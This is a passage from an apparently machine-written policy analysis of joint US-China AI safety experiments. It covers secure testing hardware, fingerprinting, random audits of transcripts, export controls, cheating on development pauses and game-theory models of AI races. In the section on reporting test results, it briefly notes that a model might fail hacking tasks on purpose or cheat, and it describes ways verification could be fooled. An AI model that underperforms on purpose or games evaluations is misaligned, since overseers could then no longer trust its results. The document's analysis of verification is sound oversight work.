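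The owner of a secret model would still have to bring it to the site, so this design protects data centres better than models. Both sides would also have to trust whoever made the computers. To check for tampering, they could buy more machines than they need and take apart a random sample. If a supplier had tampered with 2 of 20 servers and the parties dismantled 10 at random, they would have a 24 percent chance of missing both. That figure assumes that experts would recognise the tampering when they saw it, but researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip in ways that ordinary optical inspection would not reveal.

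Cutting the site off from the internet would make a sabotaged chip less useful for stealing secrets, but the chip could still falsify a score.

### A deliberately old or small model

A simpler way to protect the newest model is to use an older one in the joint experiment. A rival has less to gain from copying a year-old model, though the owner still risks exposing methods it uses today. UK AISI's finding that open-weight models match closed ones at cyberattacks after four to seven months is a rough guide to how old the model should be for a hacking test. An eight-month-old closed model probably has few hacking abilities that a rival could not get by downloading an open-weight model.

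The parties could train a small model together using only published methods, so hardly anything except the result could leak. The model would suit experiments in which researchers look for bad behaviors that were deliberately planted in it, and both sides could publish everything.

This design requires little trust between the parties, but both have to believe that the result applies to larger and newer systems. That was already the main doubt about experiments on small models. A government that does not want to slow down could accept all the experiment's results and say that none of them applies to its latest model.

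### Computation in sealed hardware

Some chips can create a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the owner of the computer cannot read. One party could load a secret model into it and the other a secret test, and both would see only the score.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. It runs in several steps:

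1. The protected area starts up with software that anyone can inspect.

2. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running, using a key that nobody can extract.

3. The model's owner and the tester each check the statement, then send in their files in encrypted form.

4. The protected area decrypts the files, runs the test and produces a single overall score.

5. It publishes the score with a fingerprint of the model and a fingerprint of the test.

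A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the string, but the string reveals almost nothing about the file's contents. If a company later releases a different model under the same name, its customers can detect the change by comparing fingerprints. But a fingerprint cannot show whether the company submitted its best model.

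Schnabl and colleagues tested an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the available memory. It answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. It was also about 100 times slower, and processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. They expect a version with AI chips that have built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. In 2025, however, such protection did not extend across several AI chips at once, and the largest models need many.

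The parties also have to trust the chip's maker, which in this case was Amazon. Chinese and American officials would each have reason to worry about the other country's hardware. The parties could run the same test on protected hardware from several makers and accept the score only if the results agreed. This would make forgery harder but theft easier. If each of three makers' products had an independent 5 percent chance of being secretly compromised, the chance that all three were compromised, which forgery would require, would be about 1 in 8,000. But a thief would need only one compromised product, and the chance of there being at least one would be 14 percent.

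In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, a regulator sees the secret test and confirms that it is a proper one. The United States and China have no common regulator, so the model's owner would also have to worry that the "test" was really a program for stealing the model a little at a time. The two sides could publish the program and keep only the questions secret, but they would have to agree on the program first.

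Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of this trust. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a company could prove that its model scored below a danger threshold without showing anyone the model or relying on a chip maker. But Schnabl and colleagues say existing methods are orders of magnitude slower than protected hardware. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that some computations have no efficient proof of the kind an inspector would want, even if nothing has to be kept secret.

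### A rule limiting what leaves the room

The parties could let testers examine the model in a closed room and control what they take out, instead of hiding the model from them. Arms inspectors have long experience of monitoring what leaves a site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They could confirm that no truck carried a banned SS-20 missile without learning how the factory made permitted missiles.

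Limiting how much data can leave the testing room is very effective at protecting large files, such as the weights of a big AI model. If only one megabyte of results can leave the room after each test, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take a million tests. But a single one-megabyte report could hold hundreds of pages of text, and one page could describe the training method. People in the room could also leave with what they remember. Preventing that completely would require having software do all the testing, and then no expert could follow up on anything strange.

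*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the check at the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The method fingerprints everything that goes in or out, and is designed to work without a chip that both sides trust. The rival can later pick some of the fingerprints at random and ask the owner to repeat those computations in a closed room. If 300 random checks all match, the rival can be 95 percent sure that less than 1 percent of the traffic was false.

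*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds protections to this kind of recomputation. The closed room would have no network connection, several different computers would repeat each calculation, and the operators would wipe the memory to prevent leaks. Both sides would still need to guard the room against hidden cameras, radio transmitters and dishonest staff.

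### One test reported in three ways

Suppose an American company's model completes 34 of the 100 hacking tasks from the earlier example, in which 30 successes is the danger threshold. The company could report this to a Chinese team in three ways.

The company could report only that the model is over the threshold. The Chinese team would then learn that the model is dangerous by the agreed definition, but not by how much or at which kind of attack. This would be enough to trigger a treaty rule, but the report would be hard to believe without sealed hardware or an observer in the room, because the team could not tell whether the company had run the test. A "safe" result would be even harder to believe, since the model might have refused the tasks or failed them on purpose.

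Even a report this short reveals more when the parties repeat it. There are 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100. If the Chinese team could choose a new threshold each time and the model's score stayed the same, seven verdicts would be enough to work out the exact score.

If the company instead reported the score of 34, the Chinese team could run the same tasks on its own models. If its best model completed 22, the team would know roughly how far behind it was, and its government might respond by spending more on cyberattacks. The comparison would also make the report a little easier to check, because a score of 3 from a company with much better models would look suspicious. But the team still couldn't tell whether the company's model had cheated, or how many of the 34 successes were real.

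Full transcripts would settle most of these doubts. The team could read how the model completed each task, look for cheating and debate the attempts that nearly worked. It still could not check whether the company had withheld a better model. But the transcripts would also give the team 34 successful attacks, a detailed picture of how the model reasons, and material for training another model to imitate it.

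As a compromise, the Chinese team could choose 10 of the 100 transcripts at random after the test, and the company would hand over only those. If the company had falsified 20 transcripts, it would have about a 90 percent chance of getting caught. The company would have to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every transcript before the draw so that it couldn't rewrite the chosen ones undetected. The team would see only a tenth of the dangerous material, but even one working attack may be too dangerous to share.

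### Why checking and secrecy conflict

The three reports illustrate that making a result easier to check often makes it more revealing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each inspection would have made cheating harder but spying easier. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

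Daley thinks AI makes the conflict worse, because it helps analysts draw conclusions from small pieces of information. Harmless-looking reports about a laboratory's computers might together reveal how often it runs experiments. If an analyst combined them with electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements, they might also show when the next model was due. A government has to consider what its rival could learn from stored records using the AI systems of five years from now, as well as today's.

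He recommends testing how much each method leaks before anyone relies on it, including when a rival makes repeated requests. The inspected party should also be able to see exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. He expects some leakage to remain whatever engineers do. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful that new tools can make rules on AI credible without forcing countries or companies to expose their secrets.

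Harack's hope is reasonable for narrow claims, where rivals can agree in advance to share only the answer to a precise question. A fingerprint can show that two models are identical without revealing anything else, and random checks can replace a complete record. The hope is less reasonable for open-ended research, because rivals cannot know in advance what they will need to see when an experiment surprises them. In UK AISI's inquiry into Mythos 5, for example, a score alone would have been useless.

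### Export controls and other legal barriers

Even if two governments were satisfied with the safeguards, their own laws could still restrict joint experiments. Bucknall and colleagues describe some of the American rules. Researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and check their own work against the Commerce Control List of goods and technology that need special care. A government committee reviews foreign investments that could affect national security, so a laboratory partly owned by China might need its approval.

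Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if it happens in the United States. A Chinese engineer who watched an American team set up a test might therefore need a licence. Public information is generally exempt, which is another advantage of testing open-weight models. China also restricts exports of some data and algorithms, so its researchers could face similar problems.

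Chips are the most sensitive item. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China to preserve its lead in AI. A neutral site full of those chips, with Chinese staff free to take them apart, would conflict with that purpose. A test of a small model could use older chips and avoid most of this conflict.

The American government has so far kept chip controls separate from cooperation with China on AI. It left them out of the incident alert system it proposed to Chinese officials in September 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This was easy because governments can warn each other about accidents without advanced chips, but a shared laboratory would need them.

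Governments can license or exempt an experiment they want. The United States, for example, flew tonnes of measuring equipment to a Soviet nuclear test site. Companies and universities cannot change the rules, so a private project like the one that put American seismologists near Semipalatinsk would probably need official permission from the start.

### What engineers had demonstrated by late 2026

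By late 2026 engineers had made several of these protections work on a small scale, but the American and Chinese governments had not used them in a joint test. Schnabl and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration, using sealed hardware with a small model. Bucknall and colleagues also cite early trials of testing environments that kept the questions private.

Work on recomputation had reached the pilot stage by mid-2026. The hardware firm Amodo was building a system that recorded network traffic and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing was running a testbed on slightly older H100 chips, and a government-funded team of attackers was trying to defeat its protections. The attackers controlled the test plan and published their findings, including the failures. This arrangement should produce better evidence than a company's demonstration of its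 own product.

Researchers had also measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley warns that these results do not show how well the methods would work against a government with a large spy agency.

The neutral site was the least developed of the designs. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed trusted clusters as something to be built. They also expected that a determined state could get around most of the technical protections until research had advanced much further. The methods closest to ready, such as staff interviews and whistleblower protections, relied on people. These can expose a lie about which model a company submitted, but they do not stop visitors from remembering what they saw.

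Researchers from the US and China were at least working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) examines what the two countries could verify jointly and the limits of doing so. Its subject fits the ranking by Bucknall and colleagues, which places verification methods among the safest subjects for rivals to share.

An American and a Chinese team could therefore have tested an open model together in 2026 with little risk to either side, and a small secret model with somewhat more risk. To test a secret frontier model, they would have had to rely mainly on guards, contracts and the participants' discretion. UK AISI and Anthropic managed with similar arrangements, but Britain and an American company had much less to fear from each other.

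## Whether the parties would hold back while the experiment runs

The fourth premise is that rivals stop looking for an answer on their own while a joint experiment runs. On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, dismissed a pause in AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. If Chinese officials think the same about the United States, both countries will keep racing even if both would rather stop.

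### Replacing, slowing or informing a race

Suppose two states want to know whether today's safety methods will work on a model trained with ten times as much computing power. A joint experiment replaces the race on this question if neither state trains such a model until a joint team has tested one. It slows the race if both keep training larger models within a limit that rises as results come in. It only gives them information if both train as fast as they can and read the joint team's findings along the way.

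Most of the precedents gave the parties information but did not stop them racing. The United States exploded six other bombs while Soviet scientists were in Nevada for the 1988 experiment, and ITER's members keep their own fusion programmes. The exchange of technical practices that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend would also leave the United States and China free to race. So would "AI safety in parallel", which *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls modest but vital.

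The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a much more ambitious plan, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the timetable summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

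An experiment that only informs a race doesn't require anyone to hold back, so it doesn't depend on the fourth premise. It may still help both governments make better decisions. But one of them will probably build the larger model before the joint team has finished, and both will bear the risk.

### How much of its lead a leader could lose

Suppose one side is 9 months ahead, and both agree to stop frontier development during a 12-month joint experiment. The leader stops, but the other side secretly continues at half its usual speed, because it has to hide its work. It makes 6 months of progress, which cuts the leader's advantage to 3 months.

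If the leader discovers the secret work after 2 months and restarts at once, its rival has gained only 1 month, and the lead is still 8 months. If restarting takes another month, the lead falls to 7.5 months. The loss equals the speed of the rival's secret work multiplied by the time before the leader responds, so a shorter experiment also limits the loss.

| Length of experiment | Lead left if the rival works at half speed undetected | Lead left if the rival works at full speed undetected | Lead left if the rival works at half speed and the leader restarts after 3 months |
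|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | None: the rival is 3 months ahead | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 months | 7.5 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |

If a rival cheats by continuing development at half speed, a three-month experiment with no inspectors is as safe for the leader as a year-long one in which inspectors catch the cheating after two months.

Half speed may be realistic even for a rival that doesn't have to hide. Followers learn much by copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped gives them nothing new to copy. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress by copying. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to close that gap. These numbers come from a scenario, so they only illustrate the effect. The effect would be weaker if a joint experiment leaked the leader's methods.

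Even if nobody cheats, the leader gives up a year of better products and the chance to learn the answer first. Companies and countries outside the agreement also keep developing AI.

NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, argues that restraint would hurt the United States more than China. It says China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. That is a reason to insist on inspection, but trade disputes are an imperfect guide because an American government that caught China cheating on a pause could start training again without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

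A smaller lead isn't always more dangerous, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it deploys early because it has no other way to win. In that case, the shared risk falls as the state behind catches up. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind usually waits, and a close race is more dangerous.

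### Why a long pause becomes harder to police

A pause is safe for the leader only if it can detect cheating and restart before its rival catches up. In Gan's model this gets harder with time, because both countries keep installing computers while their best AI models stay the same. A rival that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to uncover a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

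Close rivals have even less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up 4.4 months after the start.

Even imperfect inspection can discourage cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an ordinary race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If a country that cheats has a 32 percent chance of being caught in time and ending up in an ordinary race, cheating is worth about 2.5 on average, no more than cooperating. But a government that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so anyone who worries that a rival might misjudge its chances would want much better inspection.

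The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan uses the scenario's estimate of an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. An experiment that alarmed both governments early could therefore weaken the threat that deters them from cheating.

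*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could look for secret projects by following the money spent on chips and data centres, and by keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared laboratories and chips. A dozen researchers looking for a better training method would be much harder to find than a secret training run, which would need many chips and a lot of electricity.

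Finke describes proposals to give each country a key to the others' AI data centres, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Countries could then respond almost immediately, but a hidden data centre could run without the other countries' keys.

### How a leader could pay a rival to hold back

A rival might hold back willingly if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research.

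In the model, two states build up knowledge about AI one discovery at a time. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery will lead to transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Under the deal, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. For example, if the leader is at level 12 and the laggard at level 10, the leader's next discovery takes it to 13 and the shared one takes the laggard to 11.

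The agreement is self-enforcing because the gap never changes. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard resumes research from only two levels behind, and the leader again risks losing. If the laggard does any research, it loses its free supply of knowledge. Both also have fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying untested technology.

Cash would often work less well. If the leader paid the laggard to do nothing, the gap would grow with each discovery. Suppose a laggard five levels behind had no real chance of winning. The leader would stop paying at that point. The laggard would see this coming and start racing at four levels behind. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying at three, and so on until neither side would agree to the deal in the first place.

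Whether both parties accept the deal also depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept only when the laggard is two levels behind. If it is one level behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more levels behind, the leader prefers to race because it has little to fear.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything, so no deal is possible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard. A deal is also impossible at any gap if ordinary advances are valuable enough, because both sides want them too much to hold back. If those advances are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up without a deal.

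Stafford and Trager compare the agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The original American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without weapons objected that this was unfair, and the final treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

The treaty is a useful precedent, but the evidence on it is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons also had a powerful ally to protect them, which the United States and China do not.

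For AI, the deal would slow the race by having the laggard drop out, but it would not replace the race with an experiment, because the leader would keep working towards the breakthrough. The laggard would have to accept that the leader would get there first, which neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to do. It might be easier to accept a milder version, in which the leader shares its older safety methods and lets its rival observe its tests, and the rival agrees not to train models above a certain size.

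The pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. It can hold when the breakthrough is probably far away, or when accidents are likely or would be very harmful, because cheating then isn't worth the expense and risk. Evidence of faster AI progress in 2026 makes it harder to assume that the breakthrough is far away.

### Why each party waits for another to run the test

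Suppose two companies will both see the result of a safety test that costs 6 in total and is worth 8 to each of them. Either company would gain 2 by paying for the test alone. But it would gain 8 if the other paid, so both may wait. If the test costs 12, neither will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 16 to the two together.

Bolton and Harris showed in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) that this problem arises whenever parties can learn from one another's experiments. But they also found that a party may experiment more now if its results will encourage others to continue, because it will then learn from their experiments sooner.

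Keller, Rady and Cripps study a simpler case in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005). Each party divides its effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is either better or worthless. One of their examples is a new drug that several health authorities can try on their patients. A single success proves that the drug works. Without one, everyone gradually becomes more pessimistic and eventually gives up.

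If N parties cooperate, they should keep trying until the probability that the risky option is good falls to:

p* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

Here s is the payoff from the safe option, g is the average payoff from the risky option if it is good, and μ measures how impatient the parties are compared with how quickly a good risky option produces successes. Suppose s is 1, g is 2 and μ is 1. One party on its own should stop experimenting when the probability that the risky option is good falls to a third. Two cooperating parties should continue until it falls to a quarter. Starting at 50 percent and having no success, the pair does 58 percent more experimentation in total than the single party.

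Keller and colleagues find that parties that behave alike but act separately stop experimenting when they think the chance of success has fallen to a third. This holds however many parties there are, so adding more adds no experimentation. The encouragement that Bolton and Harris found disappears, because a party whose experiment succeeds has nothing left to learn from the others.

Sharing the costs solves this problem. Each party then compares the full value of an experiment with its own share of the bill, so two companies splitting the test that costs 12 would each pay 6 and come out 2 ahead. In the model, the parties also learn faster when they divide the burden more evenly, and taking turns in ever smaller steps can bring total experimentation close to the ideal.

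These results assume that the parties respond only to the latest evidence and ignore who has contributed. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) finds that the parties can do better with strategies that depend on past behaviour. Two governments could write such a strategy into an agreement by sharing each round of results only with a government that had paid for the previous round.

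Free-riding explains why rivals might do too little safety testing, but not why they race. In these models, one party's success doesn't hurt the others the way it does in a race. Companies in a race therefore have stronger reasons to spend on making AI more capable than on a safety test whose results everybody will see. Secrecy also affects how much parties experiment. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) finds that they always experiment more when they can see one another's actions but not the results, and sometimes too much.

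Businesses often cooperate with their competitors. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, describe firms that share basic research and then compete to sell products. When much of each firm's research would benefit its rival anyway, cooperation leads both to do more of it. That effect is desirable in a joint safety test, but a joint project that also improves AI's capabilities could speed up the race.

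### Second-rate staff and withheld ideas

A party can pay its full share and still contribute little. It might send its second-best engineers and tell them not to mention the company's most useful methods. Its partners would struggle to notice, because good research often fails too, so poor results wouldn't show that anyone had held back.

*The free-rider problem and the optimal duration of research joint ventures* (Miyagiwa and Sissoko, 2013) suggests setting an end date in advance. Suppose a successful project is worth 10 to each partner. Sending your best engineers costs you 2 each round and raises that round's chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. If there is only one round, sending them is worth 3 to you, so you do. If the project can continue forever, you can try again after a failure. When everyone works hard, another try is worth 7.5, so you lose only 2.5 by failing, and sending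 your best engineers is worth only 0.75, which is less than the 2 it costs.

Miyagiwa and Sissoko compared their theory with 1,641 projects in Eureka, a European programme for joint industrial research. The projects were planned to last 41.5 months on average, and those with higher monthly costs per partner were planned to be shorter, as the theory predicts. The data do not show whether partners with a deadline worked harder.

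A deadline could also backfire with AI. In the theory, every partner wants the project to succeed, but a government that expects to win the race may prefer an experiment that ends without a clear answer, and it could easily get one by sending weak staff. The parties can reduce this danger by asking for contributions they can measure, such as computing time, and by choosing tests that need only published methods. They could also agree to extend the pause if the result is unclear, though a leader might refuse an agreement with no fixed end.

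### Pauses short enough to keep

The simplest remedy is a short pause that covers only the question under test. If the question is whether safety methods work on a larger model, the parties could agree to wait three months before training one. They could still sell their products and make existing models cheaper. A party that is ahead is more likely to accept this than a halt to all AI research.

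A pause during the experiment works best when a party can find the answer only by doing something visible, such as a huge training run. It works badly for finding out how much AI speeds up research, because companies learn about that every day by watching their own staff, and no realistic agreement could stop them. A joint trial of research speed would therefore give the parties more information but would not replace any part of the race.

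Limits on computing power are another possible remedy. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would enforce them by tracking chips. Better training methods would weaken a fixed limit over time, including the one in the plan for an exclusive laboratory. The effect would be much smaller during a short pause. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, it falls by only 16 percent in three months.

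The leader may not have to stop completely. In Gan's model, a leader that cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 50 percent to just under 1 percent stays ahead of a rival that keeps racing. But its lead shrinks, and the result depends on how much the rival relies on copying.

A joint experiment also has to finish before the parties learn the answer by racing. If one company plans to release a larger model in eight months, a 12-month experiment on a similar model will produce results that are already known, unless the company agrees to wait. The parties will probably expect this and assign fewer good people to the experiment. Pooling computers could help the joint team start earlier, but not by much. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, two equal parties that combined all their computers would be about six months ahead of either one alone.

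The quickest experiments require very little restraint from the parties. A rival that secretly worked at half speed during a six-week test would gain only three weeks. Government institutes can already test existing models in weeks, and two governments could agree to pause before each important training run and conduct a joint test during the pause. Each would risk only a few weeks at a time and could refuse the next pause if it caught the other cheating. But a six-week test reveals more about existing models than about the ones the parties are waiting to train.

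## Whether a shared answer makes agreement easier

The argument's last premise is that rivals will agree more easily once they have learned the answer together. Supporters of joint experiments often assume this, but some answers could make agreement harder. For example, if a test shows that one side is almost certain to win, that side may see little point in bargaining.

### A race in which safety costs speed

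Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a dangerous technology, and ask whether the race gets safer when the states know more about each other. Each state has a capability x, which stands for things like its wealth and military spending and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum of μ. The state then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk of disaster). Because precautions slow it down, its performance in the race is:

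k = x − s

Better performance improves a state's chances, but luck also matters. If the rival's performance is k′, the state wins with probability:

P = e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50.

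The winner puts the technology to use. It works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. A working technology is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The symbol η stands for enmity, which is close to 0 if a state hardly minds losing and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. If the rival's safety level is s′, the state expects:

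U = sP + (1 − η)s′(1 − P)

A state that cuts safety is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. For two states that know they are equally capable, the formulas give a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race and η is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, neither state takes any risk if m is 2, but the risk of disaster is 63 percent if m is 6 and 78 percent if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves a state's chances more.

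### When it helps to know a rival's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an earlier model without luck, in which the team with the better performance always wins, as if m were infinite. This makes the formulas simple enough to compare what happens when two teams know neither team's capability, only their own, or both. In the table, x is the winner's capability and Δ is the gap between the two teams.

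| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster if μ = 2 and η = 1 | Risk of disaster if μ = 0.5 and η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(2η) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | x/(1 + η) | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/η | 42% | 67% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the risk depends on how close the race is. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45. The leading team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could catch up only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, and winning would then be worth 0.05 to it. Losing is worth the same, because the rival would get a tenth of the value of a technology that works half the time. It therefore has nothing to gain by catching up. If the gap were only 0.09, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.1, and the risk of disaster would be 90 percent. With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader could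 win without taking any risk.

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that information can be dangerous in itself. They found that teams that know nothing are always the safest, and that public information is worse than private information when enmity is highest. The first finding has little practical use, because governments can't forget what they know about their own AI programmes. The second depends on the assumption that the better performer always wins.

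Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in decisive races. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, this happens once m, which measures decisiveness, rises above 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

In less decisive races, public information is safer for two reasons. Close rivals become more careful, because cutting corners no longer improves their chances much, and weak states stop taking risks when they can see they are far behind. If each state knows only its own capability, a weak one may take risks, hoping its rival is weak too.

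Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as one example of the danger of secrecy. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Proof of the real Soviet numbers might have slowed the American programme.

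Their example of the opposite effect is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed the world that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States hurried its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. Both cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it. Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast came in the same month and involved the same rivals, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the American reaction.

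A joint test can easily make private information public, as the comparison of hacking scores described earlier would. The model implies that this is safer early in a race than late. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American scientists could forecast quite accurately how long the work would take. Governments that want to compare their best AI models should therefore probably do so while the path to much more advanced systems is still unclear.

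But neither model includes a treaty, and both sides would gain more from one when the race is dangerous. Suppose two states know they are equally capable, enmity is 0.9 and m is 10. If they race, each has an expected payoff of only 0.12. An enforceable treaty that made both take full precautions would raise that to 0.55. With m at 2, they would take full precautions anyway, so the treaty would add nothing. News that a race is close can therefore make the race more dangerous and a binding agreement more attractive, but if the agreement can't be made binding, the news only adds to the danger.

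### Learning how decisive or how dangerous the race is

The states could use a joint experiment to learn about the race itself, as well as about each other's capabilities. The trial of research speed described earlier would provide evidence about decisiveness, because a small lead can grow into a large one if AI rapidly improves AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states already know m, but their formulas can still give a rough idea of what would happen if the states had to find it out.

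Suppose two equally capable states have an enmity of 1, and m is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If they never find out which, they behave as if it were 6, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent. If they find out, the risk is zero when m is 2 and 80 percent when m is 10, for an average of 40 percent. The experiment lowers the average risk, although half the time it makes the race more dangerous. But if m is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the states take no risk as long as they don't know which. Learning the answer raises the average risk to 17 percent, because they cut corners if m is 3. So it is hard to say in general whether learning about decisiveness does good or harm.

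Learning about the danger has a clearer effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when a disaster would do more damage, states are often more careful and never less careful, whatever they know about each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the effect in more detail by modeling two AI companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading company's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster can end both companies' profits.

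If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, and if it is high, only holding back is stable. At levels in between, both are stable, and what the companies do depends on what they expect of each other.

Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced, and by 2 percent if they kept pace with safety research. Racing would add 2 percentage points of growth a year, so it would be worth the danger to them only if the risk of disaster were below 2 percent a year. If they had been holding back because they thought the risk was 5 percent, and a joint test showed it was 1 percent, they would have good reason to start racing.

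Even if that is the right decision for the companies, it might be wrong for everyone else, because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. A 1 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe could still be far too high for the public. Governments should count more of the harm, so they might still favour limits given the same result.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that holding back is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest systems until release, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A joint test of released models would do nothing about this, even if it measured the danger correctly.

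### Why some deals depend on ignorance

Suppose one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years. Each harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 20 in a bad one, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If both dislike risk, they will agree to share their harvests, which gives each 60 sacks every year. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they have agreed, the farmer who is about to have a good year will refuse. Because the forecast would prevent the agreement, both farmers would prefer beforehand not to hear it.

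The economist Jack Hirshleifer proved a general version of this in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He showed that people who dislike risk would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. After that, they no longer mind hearing the news.

He also noted an important exception for information that improves what people produce. If the forecast comes early enough for the farmers to use it in choosing a crop, the larger harvest may be worth more than the lost insurance. A test that shows only which government will win is like a forecast that comes after planting. A test of whether AI is controllable is mostly like the early forecast, because both governments can use it to decide whether to build AI.

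Political support for sharing can depend on ignorance in the same way. Bostrom (2011) suggests in *Information Hazards* that elites might stop supporting a social safety net if they knew that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it.

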